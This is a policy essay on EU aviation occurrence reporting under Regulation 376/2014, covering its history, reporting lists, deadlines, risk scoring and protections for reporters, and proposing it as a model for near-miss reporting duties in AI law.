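# EU aviation occurrence reporting as a model for AI near-miss reporting duties

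## Near misses, hazards and the origins of aviation's reporting duty

In occurrence reporting, pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and other aviation workers report events that endangered an aircraft or could have done so, whether or not anyone was harmed. In the European Union, *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) requires listed groups of professionals to report such events within 72 hours of learning of them. Most laws on artificial intelligence (AI) require a company to report to the authorities only after a system has done harm, so the company does not have to report a failure that somebody caught in time. How much AI law could usefully borrow from the aviation duty depends partly on that duty's purpose and origins.

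A near-collision at Nice on the night of 21 September 2025 is the kind of event the aviation reporting duty is meant to catch. An Airbus A320 of the Tunisian airline Nouvelair, with 182 people on board, was cleared to land on the northern runway. Its crew instead lined up with the southern runway, some 310 metres to the side, where an easyJet A320 with 176 people on board was taking up position for departure. The details come from BEA's *Serious incident between the Airbus A320 registered TS-INP operated by Nouvelair* (2025), the preliminary report of France's air accident investigators. The reading on the arriving aircraft's radio altimeter, which measures the distance to whatever lies below, fell from 39 feet to 10 in one second and then rose to 24. BEA thinks the altimeter very probably detected the other aircraft. The Nouvelair crew broke off the landing without touching the runway and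 landed safely sixteen minutes later. The investigators recorded no consequences or damage, but the easyJet captain and the tower controller both belong to groups that must report such an event.

### Accidents, serious incidents, occurrences, near misses and hazards

Aviation uses terms more strictly than everyday speech does, and most of its definitions come from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets worldwide aviation standards. ICAO's *Safety Management* (2016) defines an accident as an event in the operation of an aircraft in which someone dies or is seriously injured, the aircraft takes damage that would normally need major repair, or the aircraft goes missing. The loss of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic in June 2009, with 228 people on board, was an accident. A flight on which turbulence breaks a passenger's ankle also counts,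 because ICAO treats any fracture as a serious injury except simple breaks of the fingers, toes or nose.

An incident is any event, other than an accident, in the operation of an aircraft that affects or could affect safety. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010), which governs accident investigation, defines a serious incident as one whose circumstances indicate a high probability of an accident. The first typical example in its annex is a near collision that required an avoiding manoeuvre. BEA classified the Nice event as a serious incident.

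A "near miss" is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Regulation 376/2014 does not define the term, but investigators use it. *Definition of a serious incident*, from Switzerland's safety investigation board (STSB), gives a near miss as an example of aircraft converging unintentionally. At Seville in 2024, a Ryanair Boeing 737 taking off with 179 people on board cleared an aircraft that had taxied onto the runway by mistake. The gap was 50 feet, according to the Irish Examiner's *Cork-bound Ryanair plane narrowly avoids collision during Seville take-off*. Some near misses leave a comfortable margin, so not every near miss is a serious incident in aviation.

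The broadest term for an event is "occurrence". The 2014 regulation defines it as any safety-related event that endangers an aircraft, its occupants or anyone else, or that could do so "if not corrected or addressed". The term covers aviation accidents and serious incidents. It also covers a structural defect that a mechanic finds while the aircraft is in a hangar, because the defect could endanger people or the aircraft if it were not corrected.

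Unlike all of these, a hazard can exist without anything having happened. ICAO defines it as a condition or object with the potential to cause or contribute to an incident or accident. The runway lights at Nice may be an example. The southern runway has had LED lights since April 2022, and at night they are much brighter than the halogen lights on the northern runway. BEA knows of other incidents in which crews may have confused the two runways, and its early findings suggest that the difference in brightness could contribute. If that is right, the hazard was also present on the nights when crews found the correct runway.

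The phrase "serious incident" needs particular care, because the EU's AI Act of 2024 uses the same two words for something else. An AI Act serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that has led, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
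- serious harm to property or the environment

In aviation, the term "serious incident" covers events up to roughly the point where serious harm occurs and the event becomes an accident, whereas the AI Act applies the term only from that point on. If an AI system had guided the Nouvelair aircraft to the wrong runway, with the same outcome, aviation investigators would still treat the event as a serious incident, but the near-collision alone would not meet the AI Act's definition.

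The AI Act places duties on providers, which develop an AI system or have it developed and put it on the market under their own name, and on deployers, which use the system in their work. California's SB 53 of 2025 places duties on frontier developers, which have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that only very large models reach.

### Why regulators stopped relying on accidents alone

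The aviation duty rests on the premise that safety-related incidents and deficiencies often come before accidents and reveal the hazards behind them. This premise appears in recital 5 of the 2014 regulation, one of the numbered reasons that precede the binding articles of an EU law. According to the recital, learning from accidents remains crucial, but systems that only react to them have proved "of limited use in continuing to bring forward improvements".

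The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2012), which accompanied the draft law, gives figures for 2011, a year with 3 fatal accidents and 38 accidents. Member states received reports of 447 aviation serious incidents and 68,386 incidents that year, or 149 serious incidents and nearly 23,000 incidents for each fatal accident. The Commission drew the relationship as a pyramid, after Herbert Heinrich, an American writer on industrial safety in the 1930s. Because lesser events vastly outnumber accidents, they provide far more material to learn from. But the figures do not establish that the events at the base of the pyramid share their causes with the crashes at the top, and most of the 68,386 incidents presumably had no connection with any later accident.

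The study's better evidence comes from two crashes. In August 2005 a Boeing 737 of the Cypriot airline Helios crashed in Greece after its cabin failed to pressurise. The same aircraft had had a pressurisation incident a few months earlier, and a reporting database run by NASA held 171 reports of air-conditioning and pressurisation problems on 737s from 1994 to 2004. In the Air France crash, the suspect parts were the Pitot probes, tubes used to measure airspeed. Airbus identified 32 events between November 2003 and the day of the crash in which ice might have disabled at least two probes, 21 of them in the last 17 months.

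The Commission concluded that proper handling of these precursors might have prevented both accidents. Some caution is warranted, because Airbus's count dates from five months after the crash, and a large database will hold earlier reports of almost any fault on an airliner as common as the 737. Anyone reading those reports in 2004 would have had to pick out the pressurisation problems from everything else. Still, the warnings existed before each crash, and an investigation that begins only after a crash cannot use them to prevent it.

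Growing traffic also meant that the accident rate had to fall again to keep the number of accidents from rising. The rate of fatal accidents in European scheduled passenger flying had improved until 2004 and then stayed roughly level. Flights had grown from about 7 million in 2000 to 9.5 million in 2010, and were forecast to reach 16.9 million in 2030. If the risk per flight stayed the same, the expected number of accidents in 2030 would be nearly 1.8 times that in 2010. The Commission warned against reading such estimates too exactly, since single crashes are hard to predict.

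The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012) describes European aviation safety as still mainly reactive, relying on better technology, regulation and detailed accident investigation, and concludes that purely reactive systems had reached their limit. As accidents become rarer, investigators also have fewer to study, and a year with three fatal accidents can reveal only a few of the ways a flight might go wrong.

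### ICAO and the force of its standards

The shift had begun internationally before the EU acted. The Convention on International Civil Aviation, signed at Chicago in 1944, created ICAO, whose Assembly now has 193 member states. ICAO's Council of 36 states adopts Standards and Recommended Practices, which appear as annexes to the convention.

States "will conform" to a Standard but need only endeavour to conform to a Recommended Practice. Under Article 38 of the convention, a state that does not comply with a Standard must notify ICAO of the difference, and ICAO informs the other states. ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025), a letter to governments with the amended text attached, describes this as "conditional binding force", meaning that a Standard binds a state to the extent that the state has not notified a difference. The procedure favours adoption, because an amendment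 takes effect unless a majority of states register disapproval, and ICAO treats silence as assent. ICAO acknowledges in the same letter that the timeliness of notifications of differences "is not entirely satisfactory".

ICAO has audited its members' safety oversight since 1999, according to its *Safety Management* web page. An audit can expose gaps, but the European Commission found in 2012 that ICAO lacked the means to enforce its rules on occurrence reporting and that European states had implemented them differently. In practice, a pilot's or airline's duty to report therefore comes from national or EU law.

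### From Annex 13 to Regulation 376/2014

ICAO's Council adopted Annex 13, on the investigation of aircraft accidents, in 1951. Its method was reactive, with investigators establishing why an aircraft crashed and recommending changes to prevent further crashes. ICAO later added provisions on incidents, and by 2012 its rules required states to run occurrence reporting systems, analyse the data and use it to improve safety.

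The EU made occurrence reporting compulsory through Directive 2003/42/EC, which required each member state to set up a mandatory system and listed the kinds of professionals who had to report. The directive defined "occurrence" more narrowly than the term is used now, as a defect, fault or other irregular circumstance that had influenced flight safety, or might have, without resulting in an accident or serious incident. A separate directive on investigations covered accidents and serious incidents. Two regulations in 2007 created the European Central Repository, a shared database of member states' reports, and set the rules for access to it. By September 2012, the repository held about 628,000 occurrences.

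France and Germany had roughly equal traffic and fleets, yet France collected about 45,000 occurrence reports a year and Germany about 1,500. The European Commission traced the gap to how each country had put the directive into national law. France encouraged reports of any incident relevant to safety, including those not on the directive's lists, and had penalties for people who failed to report, while Germany read the directive narrowly. The thirtyfold difference in reports therefore did not mean that French skies were thirty times as dangerous. The base of the accident pyramid also depends on reporting rules as well as on what happens in the air.

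Pilots, controllers and technicians agreed that people in some member states did not report occurrences because they feared blame or punishment, and some of those the Commission consulted gave examples of employers dismissing staff after a report. The directive also encouraged voluntary reporting systems but did not require them, so hazards outside the mandatory lists, or seen by people with no duty to report, could go unrecorded.

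The reports that did reach the repository were hard to use. Entries were often incomplete, and states coded similar events differently. To protect the people and companies involved, EU rules withheld the narrative account of what had happened, even from the safety authorities that consulted the database. Twenty member states told the Commission that they never or very rarely used the data. The directive did not require them to do anything with it, and some did not analyse even their own reports. Of the failings the Commission listed, the lack of analysis seems the most basic, because reports can help prevent accidents only if someone analyses them.

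The Commission considered three remedies and chose the intermediate one, in which member states kept their reporting systems but took on much firmer obligations. It rejected a light revision that relied on guidance where possible, and a transfer of the whole task to the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), the EU's aviation regulator.

Conferences in 2006 and 2010 called for an ICAO annex devoted to safety management. In February 2013 the ICAO Council adopted Annex 19, built largely from provisions in six older annexes, including Annex 13. The 2016 second edition turned earlier guidance on protecting safety information into Standards and Recommended Practices. In June 2025 the Council adopted a further amendment, which applies from 26 November 2026 and requires each state's safety data system to use both proactive and reactive collection methods. Annex 13 remains in force, and The Tribune's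 *Global aviation body tightens rules for independent probes* describes a revision, due to take effect in November 2028, that aligns the two annexes.

The European Parliament and the Council adopted Regulation 376/2014 on 3 April 2014, and it has applied since 15 November 2015. The choice of a regulation mattered after the experience of France and Germany, because a regulation binds directly in every member state, whereas each state must write a directive into its own law. Regulation 376/2014 expanded the definition of "occurrence" to include accidents and serious incidents in aviation, and required both states and organisations to set up voluntary reporting systems. It also placed duties on the companies through which most reports already passed, and required companies and authorities to analyse the reports they received.

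## What aviation law requires people and companies to report

Regulation 376/2014 adds detail to an international standard that is only a few lines long. ICAO's *Annex 19 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (second edition, 2016) required each state to set up a mandatory safety reporting system "that includes the reporting of incidents" and a voluntary system to collect whatever the mandatory one missed. Chapter 5, which contained both duties, did not specify who had to report, which incidents they had to report or how quickly, so each state had to settle those points in its own law.

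Amendment 2 to Annex 19, applicable since 26 November 2026, seems to have removed the annex's own requirement for states to have a mandatory reporting system. The marked-up text that ICAO sent to governments appears to replace it with a duty to feed the data from a state's mandatory systems into its wider system for safety data. According to a note, those mandatory systems stem from other ICAO annexes and procedures, which deal with particular sectors of aviation. On this reading, Annex 19 now relies on other annexes to require mandatory reporting, but it still requires states to run a voluntary system. The change probably matters little inside the EU, where Regulation 376/2014 requires both systems.

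Amendment 2 requires states to classify reports in a vocabulary aligned with international ones, which the 2016 edition only recommended. ICAO's *Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2026), a slide presentation for regulators in the Middle East, lists the new title of Chapter 5 as "Development of Safety Intelligence". The old title referred to collecting, analysing, protecting and sharing data. Dandy Booksellers' page *Annex 19* lists a third edition dated November 2025, which presumably incorporates the amendment.

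### Two conditions for a mandatory report

Under Article 4(1) of the European Union's regulation, an occurrence must meet two conditions before anyone has to report it. It must be one that "may represent a significant risk to aviation safety", and it must fall into one of four categories:

- the operation of the aircraft
- its technical condition, maintenance and repair
- air navigation services and facilities
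- aerodromes and ground services

Neither condition requires actual harm. The word "may" also keeps the threshold low, because a reporter only has to conclude that the risk might have been significant.

The regulation does not define "significant risk". If mechanics and controllers had to interpret the phrase for themselves, reporting would vary from person to person, much as it varied between France and Germany under the old directive. Article 4(5) therefore required the European Commission to adopt a list of specific events for reporters to consult.

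An event can be an occurrence even if it is not on the list. EASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting in Support of Safety Intelligence* (2026), a paper for aviation directors in the Americas, explains that the definition of "occurrence" is separate from the list so that the regulation can adapt to new risks. EASA's examples of events outside the mandatory reporting duty include minor administrative errors with no effect on safety and security breaches that other laws already cover. The security exclusion is only partial, since the list includes bomb threats, hijackings and stowaways.

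### How the Commission built the list

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1018* (2015) lists the occurrences that must be reported. Its first four annexes match the four categories in Article 4(1) and originally contained 171 entries. Many events appear in more than one annex because a pilot, a controller and an airport manager may all see the same one. The entries quoted below use the 2015 wording, but the Commission has since amended the list, and the current consolidated version dates from 25 January 2022.

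Within each annex, the Commission mostly grouped entries by the activity in which people normally see them, such as flight preparation or take-off and landing. Under a remark in most of the annexes, an event is still reportable if it happens during another activity. Sorting the entries by what triggers a report is more useful for understanding how the duty works.

Some entries cover exceeded limits. One reads "Exceedance of aircraft flight manual limitation". Others cover aircraft that come closer together than the prescribed minimum, or arrive with less than the required final reserve of fuel. Another covers an aircraft that strays from its assigned track by 10 nautical miles, or by less where the navigation standard is tighter. Each limit is set before the flight, so the reporter can check a measurement against it. An airliner that lands with less than its final reserve has still landed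 safely, but it has used fuel kept for the unexpected.

Pilots must report the activation of certain warning and protection systems, including "any flight envelope protection". The flight envelope is the range of speeds and attitudes within which an aircraft can fly safely, and the protections include the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column as a stall approaches. Pilots must also report an instruction from the collision avoidance system to climb or descend away from other traffic, and a genuine warning that the ground is too close. These events are reportable even if the system worked as designed, because earlier defences had already failed to keep the aircraft out of that situation.

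Airliners have backups for many important systems, and "Loss of redundancy of a system" is a separate entry on the list of occurrences that must be reported. When a backup takes over, the flight continues and the passengers probably notice nothing, but one more failure would make the aircraft lose the function altogether.

Some reportable occurrences do not involve a flight. A manufacturer's staff must report parts that left the factory with deviations from the design data that could lead to an unsafe condition. In design, the duty covers any failure or defect that "has resulted in or may result in an unsafe condition". Maintenance staff have a longer list, which includes serious cracks, parts of suspect origin, manuals misleading enough to cause significant errors, and wrongly assembled components discovered during an inspection meant for something else.

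Some kinds of event must be reported only if the event "has or could have endangered the aircraft, its occupants or any other person". The Commission added this condition because these events are common and often harmless. It applies, for example, to wrong data in navigation equipment, misunderstood radio messages and a crew's misreading of the mode its automation is in. Many misheard words on the radio have no consequence, but a misheard altitude might put two aircraft at the same level. No instrument can distinguish the harmless cases from the dangerous ones, so the reporter has to imagine how the event could have developed.

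The widest entry covers any occurrence in which human performance contributed or "could have contributed to an accident or a serious incident". It appears five times, once each for flight operations, maintenance, air navigation, aerodrome management and ground handling. It covers errors that nobody thought to list. It is also the vaguest, so two conscientious people could easily disagree about whether a particular error falls under it.

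Many entries fit none of these types because they name an event, such as "any rejected take-off" or a bird strike, without a threshold or condition. These entries are easy to apply, but they also capture many events that carried little risk. The regulation does not state outright whether a listed event always meets the significant-risk condition. A crew that stops at walking pace because of a faulty indicator light could argue that its rejected take-off did not meet that condition, but a cautious airline will presumably report the event anyway.

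Hardly any of the entries for airliners require damage or injury. The clearest exceptions are lightning and hail, which must be reported only if they damage the aircraft or affect one of its systems.

The fifth annex is a simplified list for lighter aircraft, gliders, balloons and airships, with 59 entries in the original text. Its thresholds for reporting are often higher. The pilot of an airliner must report any bird strike, but the pilot of a small propeller aircraft must report one only if it caused damage or affected an essential function. The small aircraft's pilot must report a near collision only if someone had to make an emergency manoeuvre to avoid it. The list omits the catch-all entry on human performance. Other entries are specific to the type of craft, such as a glider pilot's failure to release the tow rope by normal means, or a balloon's pilot light going out permanently.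 According to the regulation's recitals, the duty is simpler because the hazards and risks of light aircraft are very different.

### Who must report, and how quickly

Article 4(6) places the duty on individuals rather than on companies alone. It names seven groups by the work they do:

- the pilot in command or, if the captain cannot report, the next crew member in the chain of command
- people who design, manufacture, maintain or modify aircraft and their parts, or who monitor their continuing airworthiness
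- people who sign an airworthiness review certificate, or who release an aircraft or part to service
- air traffic service staff who need state authorisation for their work, such as controllers, and flight information officers
- people with a role in the safety management of an airport
- people who install, maintain, repair or inspect air navigation facilities
- ground handlers, including those who fuel, load, de-ice and tow aircraft

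A first officer therefore has to report only when the captain cannot, and cabin crew normally have no mandatory duty.

For pilots, the duty to report also depends on where the aircraft is registered and which state oversees its operator. At Nice, the Nouvelair captain had no duty under Article 4(6) because both the aircraft and the airline were Tunisian. The tower controller did have a duty, so French authorities would have learned of the event from the controller even if the easyJet crew had noticed nothing. Because the groups required to report overlap, a report does not depend on the person who made the mistake.

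Individuals normally report to their employer or to the organisation that uses their services. Where no such route exists, they report directly to a national authority or to EASA. Every organisation covered by the regulation must run a mandatory reporting system and appoint at least one person to handle reports independently. Small organisations may agree a simpler arrangement with the authority, and may share the work with others of the same kind.

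A person has 72 hours to report an occurrence after becoming aware of it, "unless exceptional circumstances prevent this". This starting point matters most for defects, since a mechanic who finds a crack has 72 hours from finding it, even if it formed long before.

The organisation must then pass the details on as soon as possible, and no later than 72 hours after it became aware of the occurrence, even in exceptional circumstances. If it first hears of the occurrence from the employee's report, the authority may receive the details as late as six days after the employee learned of the occurrence. Organisations that EASA has certified or approved report to EASA, and the rest report to the competent authority of their own state.

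Reports go through a shared website, the European Aviation Safety Reporting Portal. According to EASA, the portal has five forms, which cover air traffic management, flight operations, technical matters, aerodromes and general aviation. An organisation with many reports can upload data files or, with its authority's approval, connect its own database to the portal.

### Voluntary reports

Article 5 requires every organisation, every member state and EASA to run a voluntary reporting system as well, which they may combine with the mandatory one. The voluntary system must accept reports of events that Article 4 does not cover, and reports from people outside the seven groups required to report. It must also accept other safety-related information that the reporter perceives as "an actual or potential hazard", even if nothing has happened.

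This test is much looser than the one in Article 4 because the reporter's own perception is enough. A pilot who found the bright lights of the southern runway at Nice distracting, but landed on the correct runway, would have no listed event to report. The pilot could still report the lights as a hazard. The airport's safety staff might have a listed event to report, because their part of the list includes "Significant deficiencies in aerodrome lighting, marking or signs". Whether mismatched runway lights are a significant deficiency is open to argument.

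The duty to forward voluntary reports is also weaker. A company must forward only those that may involve an actual or potential safety risk, and must do so "in a timely manner" rather than within a set number of hours. The company therefore decides which voluntary reports the authority sees, although member states may require it to forward all of them.

EASA also runs a confidential system under a separate 2018 regulation. Pilots, cabin crew, mechanics and others can use it to report alleged malpractice and irregularities to the agency without going through their employer. It suits problems that employees would be reluctant to report through the company's own system, such as a manager telling staff to skip inspections.

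### What a report contains and how authorities score the risk

Article 7 of the European Union's regulation sets a minimum content for every report in a database, because entries under the old directive were patchy. Each report must include a headline, date, location, category, type of event and narrative of what happened. Reports about aircraft must also include details such as the registration, the operator, the phase of flight and whether the weather was relevant. An authority may enter "unknown" where it lacks information, but should avoid this as far as possible.

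Each report must also include a risk classification. The company proposes one, and the competent authority or EASA reviews it, amends it if necessary and endorses it under a common European scheme. The Commission was supposed to develop that scheme by 15 May 2017, but it came much later, in Delegated Regulation 2020/2034, which sets out the method, and Implementing Regulation 2021/2082, which governs its use. The duty to classify took effect only once both regulations were in force, so for at least five years after Regulation 376/2014 began to apply, EU law did not require a risk classification.

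Annex 19 defines safety risk as the predicted probability and severity of a hazard's consequences, and the European scheme has a score for each. To score severity, the assessor identifies the type of accident the event would most likely have become, such as a runway collision. The assessor then estimates how many people that accident could have killed, largely from the size of the aircraft. The severity score is one of six letters, from A (no likelihood of an accident) to X (a catastrophe with many deaths).

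The scheme's other score, called "probability", measures how close the event came to the accident, not how often such events occur. The assessor considers eight barriers that can prevent an accident or reduce its harm. They range from the design of aircraft and equipment, through planning, procedures, the awareness of crews and controllers, and warning systems, to last-moment recovery and whatever limits the damage. Some barriers will have failed, one will usually have stopped the event, and others may have remained in reserve. Each barrier has a weight, and the total weight of those that held or remained gives a score from 9 down to 0, where 0 means that no barrier was left and the accident happened.

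The letter and the number together place the event in a matrix of low, elevated and high risk. An event that hurt nobody can therefore rank above one that caused damage. For example, two airliners that miss each other by a few metres at take-off speed should score worse than a tug that dents a parked aircraft. The weakness is that the assessor has to judge things that did not happen, including whether an untested barrier would have held. Two assessors may well disagree, which is a good reason for the authority to check the company's classification.

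### Analysis, deadlines and penalties

Besides sending reports, a company has follow-up duties under Article 13. It must analyse the occurrences it collects, singly or in groups, to find the hazards behind them. It must then decide on any corrective or preventive action, take it promptly and monitor whether it works. It must also regularly tell its staff about the analysis and follow-up of occurrences that led to action. The European Union included this last duty partly because people are more willing to report when they can see that reports lead to action.

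Two further deadlines apply if the analysis identifies an actual or potential safety risk. Both run from the date the employee reports to the company, so the company cannot extend them by informing the authority late. Within 30 days, the company must send the authority any preliminary results and the action it plans to take. It must send the final results as soon as they are available and, "in principle", within three months. "In principle" leaves room for difficult cases, such as a component that needs laboratory tests.

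Neither deadline applies if the company finds no safety risk in an event. The authority may still ask for the results of any analysis, which makes it harder for a company to close an awkward case by concluding that it involved no risk.

Article 21 requires member states to set penalties that are "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" and to notify the Commission of them. The regulation sets no amounts, so the penalty for the same failure can differ from one country to another.

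According to the recitals, penalties are meant for organisations that do not create a suitable environment for collecting reports, do not analyse them, do not act on the deficiencies they find or do not share the information. They are also meant for anyone who misuses protected information or retaliates against a reporter. Individuals who do not report can also face penalties. Someone who intentionally failed to report an occurrence they were required to report should also lose the regulation's protection against punishment if a colleague's report of that occurrence mentions them.

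### A runway incursion without contact

An invented case shows how the duties fit together. At 10:00 on Monday 7 September 2026, an airliner with 150 people on board begins its take-off at a large EU airport. A second airliner, also from an EU airline, taxis past its stopping point and onto the same runway without clearance. The controller sees it and cancels the take-off. The first aircraft brakes hard and stops 200 metres short of the second. Nobody is hurt and neither aircraft is damaged.

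The event meets both conditions in Article 4(1), since two airliners might have collided and the list covers the event under several entries. "Actual or potential taxiway or runway incursion" appears in the annexes for flight operations, air navigation and aerodromes. The first captain must also report a rejected take-off, and the controller must report an aircraft that deviated from its clearance. Both captains and the controller must therefore report, each to a different employer. If the airport's safety manager hears about the event on Tuesday, a separate 72-hour period starts for him or her then.

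Suppose that the first captain files a report at 10:00 on Wednesday, a day before the deadline, and that the airline had not heard of the event before then. For that captain and that airline, the latest dates are these:

| Deadline | Who must act | What is due |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 10 September, 10:00 | Captain | Report to the airline, within 72 hours of the event |
| Saturday 12 September, 10:00 | Airline | Details to the national authority, within 72 hours of the captain's report |
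| Friday 9 October | Airline | Any preliminary results and the planned action, within 30 days of the captain's report |
| Wednesday 9 December | Airline | Final results, in principle within three months of the captain's report |

The other airline, the air traffic service and the airport each have a similar timetable, which starts when their own employee reports. A near collision of this kind would probably also count as a serious incident under Regulation 996/2010, which would then require a separate notification so that safety investigators can begin their own inquiry.

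The most likely accident was a runway collision between two airliners, which puts the severity at or near the top of the scale. The other score measures closeness to an accident. The procedures and the taxiing crew's awareness both failed. The controller's late intervention and the other crew's braking prevented the collision, and little or nothing else remained that could have. The event would therefore score close to the accident end, and the authority should treat it as high risk. If there had been no other traffic on or near the runway, the same taxiing error would have left more barriers in place and received a less serious score.

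The first airline might find that its crew reacted well and that it doesn't need to change anything. The second might discover that several of its crews had misread the same taxiway sign, and change its briefings. The airport could then replace the sign. Each organisation analyses the part of the event it can see, and the national authority receives all of their reports.

If the second crew had noticed the mistake and stopped just short of the runway, a report could still have been due, because the list for airliners includes potential incursions as well as actual ones. The simplified list for light aircraft includes only "Runway incursion", so the pilot of a small propeller aircraft who stopped at the same spot would probably not have to report it, but could do so voluntarily.

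## How aviation law protects those who report

In the invented runway incursion, the captain who taxied past the stopping point must report his or her own mistake to the airline. The airline could dismiss the captain, and the authority that receives the details could suspend the captain's licence. A penalty for not reporting does little to overcome the fear of dismissal or suspension, because often nobody else knows about the error. A runway incursion leaves recordings and witnesses, but a mechanic who realises after a shift that he or she fitted the wrong bolt may be the only person able to report it.

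Recital 43 of the European Union's 2014 regulation cites fear of self-incrimination and prosecution as a reason people may not report. The regulation addresses this fear through "just culture", which Article 2 defines as a culture in which front-line staff are not punished for actions, omissions or decisions "commensurate with their experience and training", but gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated. Articles 15 and 16 set rules to put this into practice, some for states and others for employers.

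### The protections in Articles 15 and 16

Article 15 requires states, EASA and companies to keep the details of reports confidential. They may not use or share those details to attribute blame or liability, or for any purpose other than aviation safety. An airline could use the captain's report to rewrite its taxiing briefings, but not to decide promotions. Manufacturers and researchers who obtain data from the European Central Repository may use it only for the purpose stated in their request, and may not pass it on without written consent.

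The regulation protects names more strictly than the rest of a report. Inside a company, only the people appointed to handle reports may see personal details, unless others absolutely need them to investigate the occurrence. The national databases and EASA's may never contain them. Even without a name, colleagues could easily work out who was flying from the registration, call sign and date, which reports about aircraft still include. The regulation therefore adds a second level of protection, anonymisation, which also removes the organisation's name and anything else that could reveal an identity. Outside parties normally receive data about other companies' operations only in anonymised or aggregated form.

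Under Article 16(6), a state must not start legal proceedings over an inadvertent or unpremeditated breach of the rules that it learns of "only because" of a report under the regulation. This applies whether the report came from the person who made the mistake or from a colleague. But if the state also learns of the event from another source, such as a passenger's video or a newspaper, the protection no longer applies. Similarly, under Recital 41, states should not prosecute officials who analyse reports if their decisions were reasonable at the time and look wrong only after a crash.

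Disciplinary or administrative proceedings, such as those to suspend a pilot's licence, may still go ahead on other grounds. Article 16(7) forbids the use of information from occurrence reports in these proceedings against the reporter or anyone the report mentions, so whoever brings the case must prove it with other evidence. States may choose to extend this rule to civil and criminal proceedings.

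For most staff, the employer is probably the more immediate threat. Article 16(9) forbids employers, and organisations that use contractors, from subjecting people to "any prejudice" because of what a reporter told them. The phrase is broad enough to cover a lost promotion or worse shifts as well as dismissal. The protection applies to the person who files the report and to any colleagues mentioned in it.

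Under Article 16(11), each organisation must consult staff representatives and then write internal rules on how it guarantees just culture. Skyguide, the Swiss air navigation company, introduced a policy based on the EU regulation in 2015, according to a staff member's presentation, *Just Culture bei Skyguide* (Gurt, 2022). The company accepts that mistakes happen and does not seek to blame or punish individuals for them, but it does not tolerate gross negligence or deliberate violations. In 2017 it added an arbitration process for doubtful cases, including disputes over the handling of safety data.

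Article 16(12) requires each member state to designate a body responsible for the rules on proceedings, employers and internal policies. Staff may complain to it or inform the European Commission, and nobody may penalise them for complaining. The body can only advise on remedies and penalties, so a mechanic dismissed over a report would still need another authority or a court to act.

### Where the protection stops

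Article 16(10) withdraws the protections on proceedings, evidence and employment in cases of wilful misconduct. It also withdraws them where someone shows a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" and a profound failure of professional responsibility, and this causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises aviation safety. Ordinary negligence remains protected, so a captain who misreads a taxiway sign would keep the protections, but one who ignores repeated orders to stop before an active runway might lose them.

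The protection also does not stop states or EASA from taking any action necessary for safety, which could presumably include ordering a pilot to retrain. The person concerned may find it hard to tell such a measure from a punishment. After a serious incident, Skyguide takes the controller off duty until the first internal findings are known. It had done this more than 60 times by November 2022.

The protection has a much larger gap in criminal law. Article 16(6) applies "without prejudice to applicable national criminal law", so it does not prevent a prosecution that national law requires. Article 16(7) covers criminal trials only if a state chooses to extend it. Article 15(4) requires aviation and judicial authorities to agree in advance how they will balance the needs of justice against the continued supply of safety information, but it does not prescribe what they must agree.

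The bar on proceedings also does not cover civil claims by third parties. If the hard braking on the runway had injured a passenger, that passenger could still sue, subject only to national law.

People who intentionally fail to report lose protection, so anyone whose mistake was witnessed has a good reason to report it before the witness does. However, this condition appears only in recital 38 and is not listed in Article 16(10), so a court might hesitate to apply it against the article's wording.

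### How Annex 19 compares

ICAO's 2016 edition of Annex 19 made the protection of voluntary reports a Standard, but the protection of mandatory reports only a Recommended Practice. It seems a state could therefore compel an air traffic controller to report a mistake, use the report against that controller, and still comply with the Standard. The distinction has some logic, since voluntary reporters can stay silent if the state doesn't protect them, but people with a duty to report arguably need protection more because they have no lawful choice.

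EU law goes further than Annex 19 because Articles 15 and 16 protect mandatory and voluntary reports alike. It also requires advance arrangements with judicial authorities, which Annex 19 only recommended.

Annex 19 went further than EU law on other points. Where its protection applied, Appendix 3 barred the use of safety data in disciplinary, administrative, civil and criminal proceedings. The annex also protected organisations, whereas a reporter in EU law is always a natural person. States with freedom-of-information laws had to exempt voluntarily supplied safety data from disclosure.

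The exceptions in Appendix 3 were wide, however. An authority could lift the protection if the facts reasonably indicated gross negligence, wilful misconduct or "criminal activity" under national law. It could also release data needed for justice or safety if the benefits outweighed the likely harm to future reporting. In a country where an ordinary mistake can be a crime, the exception for criminal activity could remove much of the protection.

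### Three near misses in the Swiss courts

In Switzerland, Article 237 of the criminal code punishes anyone who disrupts or endangers public traffic, including air traffic, and so endangers life or limb. Negligent offenders face up to three years in prison, even if nobody is hurt. According to *Just Culture im Strafrecht* (Mueller, 2020), Swiss courts treat even a slight lack of care as negligence and assume that everyone can always act with the greatest possible care. Just culture tolerates everything short of gross negligence, so Swiss criminal law can punish many of the mistakes that aviation law is meant to get people to report.

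Prosecutors also have limited freedom to ignore such cases. Bärtschi (2019), in *Neues aus Literatur, Judikatur und Politik*, quotes the district court responsible for Zurich airport, which held that the authorities must investigate whenever an offence appears to have occurred.

Prosecutors charged three Skyguide controllers with negligent disruption of public traffic after near misses without injury:

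| Near miss | First court | Appeal court | Federal Supreme Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2011: two airliners on crossing runways at Zurich | Acquitted, 7 December 2016 | Convicted, 4 December 2018 | Conviction overturned, 29 October 2019 |
| 22 August 2012: an airliner and a light aircraft at Zurich | Convicted, 28 March 2019 | Acquitted, 19 February 2021 | Acquittal upheld, 29 June 2022 |
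| 12 April 2013: two airliners in the air south-east of Zurich | Convicted, 30 May 2018 | None | Conviction upheld, 27 June 2019 |

All three events happened before Regulation 376/2014 began to apply. But because the regulation leaves national criminal law intact, an EU member state with a similar offence could probably still prosecute such cases.

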